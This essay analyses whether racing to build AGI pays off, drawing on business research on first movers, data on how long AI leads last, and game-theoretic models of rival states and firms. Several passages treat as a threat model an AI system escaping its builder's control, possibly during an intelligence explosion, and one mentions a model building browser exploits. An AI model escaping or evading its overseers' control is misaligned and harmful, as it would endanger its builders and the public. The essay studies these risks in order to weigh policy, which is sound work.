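Different developers could be the first to build AGI, to deploy it, to profit from it, and to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all their rivals. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A rival could still be the first to sell a similar model to everyone.

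The history of the atomic bomb shows that being first to build a powerful technology does not always let a country dominate its rivals. The United States was the first country to build and use the bomb, and it had no nuclear rival for four years. The Soviet Union still kept its hold on eastern Europe, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb, which spies had helped it build. Either the four-year lead did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, or it did and American leaders chose not to use it.

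An advocate of racing therefore has to say which advantage of being first would make the race worthwhile. Profit may be enough for a company's shareholders, but it can't justify the risks people might take to avoid being conquered.

### Pioneers and followers in business

*First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), a review of business research on going first, describes three main advantages. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience, patents or success in research. It can take scarce assets before anyone else does. Its customers may also find it costly to switch to a later supplier. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) adds network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Followers have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, wait until it is clearer what works, enter when a new technology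 overtakes the old one, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to change.

Technological leadership is the first-mover advantage most likely to apply to AGI, because an AI system that can do research could help build its successor. But Lieberman thinks such a lead is hard to keep when technology changes quickly, since rivals have more chances to overtake the pioneer.

Chips are the obvious scarce asset. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks AI, that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, about half of the capacity ever installed is less than nine months old, so a developer has to keep buying chips to keep its advantage.

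A business that has built its software around one model may not want to switch to another. These switching costs, along with network effects, could protect a company's profits, but they would do little to protect a country from a rival's army.

Followers' advantages also apply to AGI. A competitor can train its own model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. People can also unintentionally help an attacker catch up. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from repairs that had not yet reached users, which in effect showed it where to look.

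The harder it is to predict what AGI will be good for, the more a follower can learn by watching the first developer. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, observed that pioneers often miss the best opportunities because nobody can see them yet, and may acquire the "wrong" resources, which lose their value as the market develops. A follower can let the pioneer make these mistakes. Premise 1 therefore weakens premise 3, at least if the follower can still use what it learns.

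Business history offers little evidence that being first is generally an advantage. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes how researchers lost faith in the idea. In 1993, Golder and Tellis found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been forgotten, so many of the "pioneers" in earlier studies were followers. In 1997, VanderWerf and Mahon found that studies were far more likely to report an advantage if they measured success by market share. The pair found no evidence of an advantage when they excluded market share and some other doubtful features of study design. In 2003, Boulding and Christen found that pioneers made lower profits on average in the long run.

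Pioneers do better where markets and technology change slowly. The European companies that led in second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. If AI continues to change quickly, the first company to sell AGI may lose its advantage too.

But a company that comes second in an ordinary market can stay in business, whereas a developer with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rivals from ever catching up, so they would have no chance to use what they had learned. The business evidence is therefore relevant to the benefits of being first to deploy or to profit, but is of little use in judging whether AGI would bring domination.

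### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument that the first to build AGI would gain a decisive lead has three steps: AI speeds up AI research, this turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability, and the leader uses that capability to gain power.

Bostrom gave a simple formula for the first step in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

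Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress speeds up if this effort grows faster than recalcitrance and slows down if recalcitrance grows faster, as it might when the remaining improvements are harder to find.

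The essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, multiplies two trends to estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Improvements that developers make after the main training run could raise the estimate to 75-fold.

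The essay also expects the trends to weaken. Training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity, and the essay allows for another 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms. Together, over a decade, these would multiply the effective computing power used in training by ten million. That is about fivefold a year, down from more than tenfold now. So the first step needs AI that can do researchers' work, enough computing power for its experiments, and improvements that don't run out too soon.

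The second step depends on growth accelerating. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, both follow the same path, and we can measure capability with a single number. If that number doubles every twelve months, A's system is always about 1.2 times as capable as B's. But suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on.

| Months since A started | A's capability | B's capability | Ratio |
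|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

A's advantage grows enormously, but B stays three months behind. Growth must eventually reach some limit, and B reaches it three months after A. Accelerating research therefore gives A a larger advantage but no more time to use it. A's lead in time would grow only if A also improved faster than B did at the same level, perhaps because A had more chips. If B steals A's model, the lead may disappear at once.

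The third step, turning capability into power, takes more than clever software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the greatest speed-up in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and a smaller one where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A new weapon needs factories, materials and tests as well as a design. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

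Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them. Either task would be extremely complex, and nobody could test the plan under real conditions. The rival could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, or control systems disconnected from outside networks. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

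Fearon's argument contradicts Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of one to three years might be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Neither claim has been tested. Fearon's is stronger in one respect, because a defender needs only a few surviving weapons, so an attacker would have to be almost certain of success. But his argument doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't rule out winning without an attack. Fearon himself worries that AGI could help individuals and small groups undermine a society from within, and a state could presumably use it in the same way.

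### How long leads have lasted

Companies' leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI combines scores from over 50 standard tests into an index of how capable each model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

These leads are counted by model, so a company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI led for over six months before Google overtook it in March 2025, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with its successor, o1, for 98. Globaia, a website that uses the same data, counts 12 changes of leading company from GPT-4's release to the record of November 2026. After GPT-4 lost the lead, a company therefore held it for about twelve weeks at a time, on average.

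But a company can stay in first place without being far ahead. If it releases a slightly better model every few weeks, it may lead for a year while its rivals are never more than a few weeks behind. Some changes of leader on the index also fall within the margin of error. And a model's lead starts at its release, so the index doesn't show how long the developer had already been using it.

The lead kept changing in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind on 166 points. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. It also replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis.

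Countries have kept their leads longer than companies have. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. An American company can lose its lead to another American company while the United States keeps its own. When an American politician and an American chief executive both say that "we" must be first, they are talking about different leads, and there is better evidence that the country's lead would last than that the company's would.

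The lag of open-weight models shows how soon anyone can download something close to the best. In May 2026, Epoch AI put them four months behind the leading closed models on average since January, with a gap of 8 points. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

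A company can lead in capability without leading in profit. A natural commercial test would compare OpenAI, which had the top model for most of 2023, with Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Revenue would be a poor measure, because it leaves out the cost of training and running the models. Most of the revenue figures newspapers print for the two companies are also unaudited, and many are a recent month's sales scaled up to a year. Lieberman and Montgomery similarly wanted researchers to look at pioneers' profits rather than their market share, because the first company in a market will have a large share of it at some point, whether or not it succeeds.

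The economist Brad DeLong used capability scores instead. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he reasoned that if the top model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the index is arbitrary. Customers with difficult problems might also pay a lot for a small edge. But if several companies can offer nearly the same thing, competition will probably keep the leader's prices down.

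### Leads once AI does the research

All this evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the research, and people spread ideas when they change jobs, publish papers and discuss their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that researchers still move between leading laboratories, and even between countries. If AI systems did the research inside one company, fewer ideas might leak out. The company could also keep its best model for its own use, so competitors couldn't train on its answers.

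A given lead in time would also matter more. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, a developer would have about 1.5 times its rival's research effort with a seven-week lead, and about 6.5 times with a seven-month lead. If growth also accelerated, as in the example with A and B, the gap would be even wider.

But followers would also have AIs doing research, including open-weight models only months behind the best. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. If each advance takes more of these than the last, catching up is easier than pulling ahead. AI could also supply some of the expertise needed to steal a model and run it.

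Short leads in the past are weak evidence that later leads will be short, and we have even less evidence that they will be long. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra. One such score may be an early sign of faster progress, but it doesn't show that leaders are getting further ahead of their rivals.

### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. One of their reasons is that winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect such an advantage seem to imagine that an AI system at some level of capability can dominate everything weaker, including systems only one level below. But power may grow gradually with capability. A developer at level 30 might then dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

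The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, and its rivals could try to prevent that by stealing its model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five is meant to withstand the most serious operations by well-resourced states. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that national leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A country might therefore attack because it feared a rival was about to dominate it, even if the rival could never have done so.

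Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of these points is conclusive. They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly helps to build a better one, could put the leader far ahead before others could react. They reply that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage unless they control the AI that provides it, and that very rapid development makes loss of control more likely.

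An advocate of racing can answer that loss of control is not certain. If the leader kept control through an intelligence explosion, a stolen model would soon be out of date, and the leader could use its own AI to strengthen its defences against theft and sabotage. This is a good reply to the claim that domination is unlikely, but a weaker reason to race, because the speed that keeps rivals from catching up also leaves the leader less time to check its own system.

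Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusion in a table of payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 4 if it races alone. They lower the 2 to 1 to allow for the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back now both give 3, so racing is no longer always the better choice. It still would be if the 4 had fallen only to 3.5. The result therefore depends on how seriously we take their doubts, and they describe the reduction as modest.

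Another possible reply is that premise 3 doesn't require domination, because being first could bring some lasting benefit even if rivals soon caught up. But a smaller benefit justifies less risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, trying to be first brought an expected gain of 0.8 and did 0.5 of harm. If followers could copy the leader quickly enough to halve the value of being first, the gain would fall to 0.4, which is less than the harm.

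### Using a lead to keep control

According to the control version of the argument, the first developer can steer or stop AGI once it is clearer what AGI does. This requires a system the developer can control and enough time to act before a rival catches up, but again, it doesn't require domination.

Aschenbrenner describes a leader who is two years ahead and spends six months of that lead on safety. With the average American lead of seven months, the United States could take the same pause and still be a month ahead, provided that China didn't speed up or steal anything. With the narrowest lead of four months, it would end the pause two months behind. A company would find it harder to stay ahead. Google overtook OpenAI's o1 after 98 days, so if OpenAI had stopped improving its models for six months after releasing o1, it would have been behind for nearly half that time.

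AI systems might be able to do six months of safety work in a few weeks, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results. To show how hard this could be, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. The head of a company might face a similar choice if a safety test gave a worrying result while a rival was only weeks behind.

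The earlier example can include both conditions. Let c again be the probability that the winner controls its system, and let d be the probability that a winner with control keeps its lead long enough to use it. Suppose being first is worth nothing extra unless both happen. The expected gain from trying is then 0.8cd, so cd has to be above 0.625, the threshold that previously applied to c alone. If c and d are both 0.75, cd is about 0.56 and racing is not worthwhile. If both are 0.8, cd is 0.64, which is just enough. The developer can't easily raise both, because testing the system for longer makes control more likely but uses up the lead.

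## Race or hold back as a single choice between two rivals

In the examples so far, the harm done by racing was a fixed number. In practice it depends partly on what rivals do, and they face the same choice. In the simplest models, each of two sides chooses once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. We can use these models to test premise 2, that someone will build AGI whatever we do, and premise 4, that trying to be first does not itself make the consequences much worse.

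### How likely a disaster has to be

If Aschenbrenner is right that each side would break a safety treaty, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A philosophy teacher disputes this in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026. The post's main result follows from a few assumptions. If both sides hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that builds AGI first and controls it wins a prize W, and its rival loses the same amount. If the first builder loses control, both sides suffer a disaster worth D, a negative number. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

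Let p be the probability that the first builder loses control. If the rival holds back, racing is worth

(1 − p)W − p|D|,

and holding back is worth 0. Racing therefore pays only if p is below

W/(W + |D|).

The threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be ninety-nine times as bad.

If the rival races, the chance of disaster is p whether or not we race. Racing gives us an even chance of the prize instead of certain defeat, so it is worth (1 − p)W more to us than holding back. Racing is therefore better unless disaster is certain.

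The table shows our payoffs when W is 10 and D is −90, so that the threshold is 10 per cent.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| We race alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| We hold back alone | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20 per cent it is a stag hunt.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a side that races while its rival holds back won't lose to that rival. So even if defeat would be as terrible as people who want to race often say, that can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

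How bad it would be to lose the race affects how much we have to trust the rival. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, we should hold back if we think the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. If our payoff from losing were −30 instead of −10, we would need to be 62 per cent confident. The more likely a disaster is, the less trust we need. With the original payoffs, we need to be 90 per cent confident when the chance of disaster is 11 per cent, just above the threshold, and 11 per cent confident when it is 50 per cent.

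The result also depends on how people value winning. Someone who thinks of disaster as human extinction may find a ratio of nine to one far too low. But an ageing leader who hopes that AGI will cure old age might want to win almost as much as he fears disaster, so his threshold would be close to 50 per cent. If losing did a side no harm, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, then whenever the chance of disaster was below about 5 per cent, both sides would prefer a race to mutual restraint and would face no dilemma.

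The median estimate of 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey is exactly the threshold for a ratio of nine to one, so a small change in either the estimate or the ratio would change which game the rivals are playing.

Whether premise 2 holds in this model therefore depends on the game. A rational rival will race in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it will race only if it doubts that we will hold back, and our own plans to race may cause that doubt. Premise 4 also depends on the rival, because our racing adds to the danger only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Tan similarly finds that delay has no value as a hedge if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

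### RAND's model of two countries

An advocate of racing may object that holding back would not prevent AGI. Abraham and colleagues at RAND grant this, since their model assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop it. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk.

The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A. The other can adopt AGI later, so it still gets a positive payoff, B, which is smaller than A in the cases that matter here. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by H, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

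| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − H |
| Country 1 accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − H | 0.5A + 0.5B − H |

When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses H. If the expected gain exceeds H, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If H is larger, it is an equilibrium for both countries to keep to the baseline, and also for both to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this case a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

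Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, before H is subtracted. If H is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would get if both kept to the baseline. If H is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.8 instead of 7, so neither gains by accelerating if the other keeps to the baseline. A country should then keep to the baseline if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do so.

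Premise 2 is true in this model by assumption, but it doesn't follow that a country should race. Even if somebody is certain to build AGI, how much they rush still matters.

The researchers also consider a version in which the countries invest round after round. If the number of rounds were fixed and known, a prisoner's dilemma would be no easier to escape. Both would accelerate in the last round, so neither would have anything to lose by accelerating in the round before, and so on back to the start. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so in the model it may appear in any round, which ends the game. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI.

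Let n be the probability that a round passes without AGI. If each country picks one strategy and keeps to it until AGI arrives, both can keep to the baseline in equilibrium when

((1 − n)/n) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − H) < K − F.

Here K is what a country earns in a round when both are careful, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With H at 1, accelerating brings a net gain of 0.8 if AGI arrives. To offset that gain, the careful strategy has to earn only about 0.09 more per round than accelerating if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, but 0.8 more if the chance is 50 per cent. This condition is demanding because a country that accelerates may well earn more in the meantime by getting products to market sooner.

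Cooperation is easier if the countries can respond to each other. In one strategy that the researchers examine, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose that a country earns 1 per round when both keep to the baseline, 0.5 when both accelerate and 1.2 when it accelerates alone. The other numbers stay the same, so a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of permanent acceleration keeps both countries at the baseline as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 59 per cent. Above that, the threat is too weak, because the game will probably end before the punishment has done much harm.

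So a country's beliefs about when AGI will arrive can determine whether it cooperates, even if its beliefs about the effects of AGI stay the same. The threat also works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, is less hopeful about repeated choices. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

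### How much danger a second racer adds

In both the post and RAND's main model, racing is the best response to a rival that races. This result assumes, much like premise 4, that once one side is racing, the other can join in without making a disaster more likely or worse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

In the RAND example, suppose that the shared loss is 3 when one country accelerates and 5 when both do. A country that joined an accelerating rival would gain 1.8 but add 2 to the loss, so it would do better to keep to the baseline. The same is true of the rival, so in the only equilibrium both keep to the baseline.

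The post's game can change in the same way. Suppose that if both sides race, both systems get built, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control and causing the disaster. The chance of disaster is then 36 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when only one side races. With W at 10 and D at −90, racing against a racing rival is worth −32.4, and holding back is worth −26. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as it is whenever each system's chance of escaping is above W/|D|, or about 11 per cent.

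An advocate could reply that the first system finished might prevent anyone from completing a second. They could also reply that the dangers might have a common cause, so that either both systems would escape or neither would. Both replies are reasonable, but the first requires the winner to have something like a decisive strategic advantage. If leads last only weeks or months, as they have among companies so far, the loser will probably finish its own system soon afterwards, and that system will bring its own dangers.

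Racing could also raise the danger by making the rival speed up, which is one of the most plausible ways premise 4 could be false. A model in which both sides choose once, at the same time, leaves this out because neither can react to the other.

### Whether the reasons for racing make the race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Another is that states are well informed, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Without defending these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds them should expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

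The first danger is war. To defeat a nuclear power, a system would have to overcome that country's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack before it was finished, perhaps by striking data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be less reason to race against them. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time for safety.

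Spying creates a similar problem. Rivals can keep up with the leader if they can steal its work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

The second danger is losing control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten its own builder if it escaped. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they also think the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make control harder.

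The third danger comes from winning the race. The few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Developing AI quickly and secretly also gives the public and elected officials less chance to prevent a coup. Someone who wants to win in order to protect democracy therefore has to explain how it would survive this concentration of power.

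If Katzke and Futerman are right, the strongest form of premise 3 undermines premise 4, because the more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more dangerous it is to compete for it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table matches these payoffs only if the second player's payoff comes first.) A state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. They argue more generally that states need less trust the more they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so an agreement could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect.

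But that gap alone doesn't determine how much trust a state needs. Suppose that states still get 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, but that racing alone is worth 9 and being left behind −8. The gap is still 9, yet a state now needs to be 90 per cent confident that the other will hold back. These payoffs are hard to rule out under the assumption of a decisive advantage, because a state left behind would be at its rival's mercy. Imperfect checks may be enough, but only if racing alone would be nearly as bad as a mutual race.

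Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would rationally go ahead. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build the system, because doing so carries the smaller risk.

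This conclusion depends heavily on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China's system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and American leaders cared only about avoiding these two outcomes. They should then hold back if they thought Chinese dominance would be less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. Officials may not make this comparison carefully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

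The criticism in *The Manhattan Trap* also applies only to people who expect a decisive military advantage. A company racing for profit doesn't need that assumption, and neither does a government that hopes to set technical standards. They may still be underestimating the danger, but they can't be accused of contradicting themselves.

### What changes when one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be developed safely.

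The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The researchers chose 15 per cent after looking at expert surveys, in which median estimates for extinction were often around 5 per cent, but 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The researchers call their figure an estimate of the risk of catastrophe in general, but it is a judgement, since the surveys don't give it.

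A safe victory is worth 1. Without a disaster, the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything and more if the benefits spread. A disaster does both states the same amount of harm, which can be greater than 1. The front-runner is more likely to win if both make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses improves its chances. These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.

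| World | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races |
| Pre-emption | Both race |

Subversion can't arise when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, a disaster means a loss of 2, and the winner takes everything. If there is also fairly little uncertainty about who will win, the paper's formulas imply that the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the front-runner pauses. For the laggard, that gain is worth the danger. The front-runner still does better by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and racing would not raise its chances enough to justify the added risk of disaster.

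This matters to any country that thinks it is ahead. Its leaders may be right that the rival will race whatever they do, but they may still be better off holding back. Premise 2 is then true from their point of view, but it gives them no reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues also find that more uncertainty widens the range in which pausing is rational. The formulas in their appendix give the following results for two evenly matched states. The harm from a disaster is measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

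| | Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | Smaller prize, low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Both can pause in equilibrium if a disaster costs more than | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pausing is better even against a racing rival if a disaster costs more than | 8.9 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

Cutting corners helps a state less when the winner is harder to predict. If its rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when the winner is easier to predict, but only to 68 per cent when the winner is harder to predict. In both cases, it runs a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. States also have less reason to race if the winner gains less or the loser still shares in the benefits.

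In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so someone always builds superintelligence. The uncertainty is therefore about who will win, although they describe it as being about whether anyone can build superintelligence. This makes it race uncertainty rather than outcome uncertainty, because the states in the model know both the risk of disaster and how bad it would be. An advocate of racing who appeals to unpredictability therefore can't use this result. To the extent that nobody knows who will win, the result counts against racing.

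Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm. They point to open letters, opinion polls and government actions, including the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and an agreement in 2024 to form an international network of safety institutes. These actions show that governments took the danger seriously at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would give up now to avoid it, especially as President Trump was still calling in September 2026 for the United States to stay ahead of China.

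### More than two developers

Two-sided models simplify a field in which many organisations are working on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably never serious contenders, but trust still gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each of ten developers is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all nine of a developer's rivals hold back is only 39 per cent.

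*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster.

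There is also a critical number of firms below which they expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. As Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

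Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100, and a 40 per cent chance of giving the winner 100. The winner's expected payoff is then 40 − 60, or −20. But a firm that stays out while others race still expects to lose 60. If ten equally matched firms race, each expects to lose only 56, because it has a one in ten chance of winning the race. All ten therefore race, although each would be better off if none did.

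Each firm in this example can truthfully say that someone will build AGI whatever it does. But premise 2 is true for each firm only because the others reason the same way. It can therefore be true for a single firm but false for the industry, which could stop if the firms acted together. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why some companies continue to race while calling for rules that would bind everyone.

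The critical number is a theoretical result and doesn't establish whether today's industry is above or below it, but it does affect which policies would help. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number, the extra resources make disaster more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes do better by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its competitors then slow down too.

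Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects less from one firm's restraint. In his model, when one firm slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit comes from a rule that binds every firm. He also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

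Gan tries to measure how much danger competition adds. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If they all researched at the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. He attributes about 65 per cent of this difference to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each company counting only its own share of the danger it creates. If racing brings only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 44 per cent of the difference.

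If these numbers were even roughly right, premise 4 would be badly wrong. But the 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he says they are not estimates. The benefit of going slower also depends on his assumption that safety research keeps making later systems less dangerous. Without that progress, going slower could add danger, because companies would spend longer running risky systems.

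### When nobody knows the probabilities

In all these models, the players know the probability or cost of disaster. Someone who believes AGI is unpredictable will say that nobody knows these numbers in reality.

Greater uncertainty about p gives a decision-maker who goes by expected value no extra reason to race, unless its average estimate of p also falls. In the post's game, every payoff rises or falls in proportion to p, so only the average estimate matters. A government that thinks p is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent should act as if p were 10 per cent.

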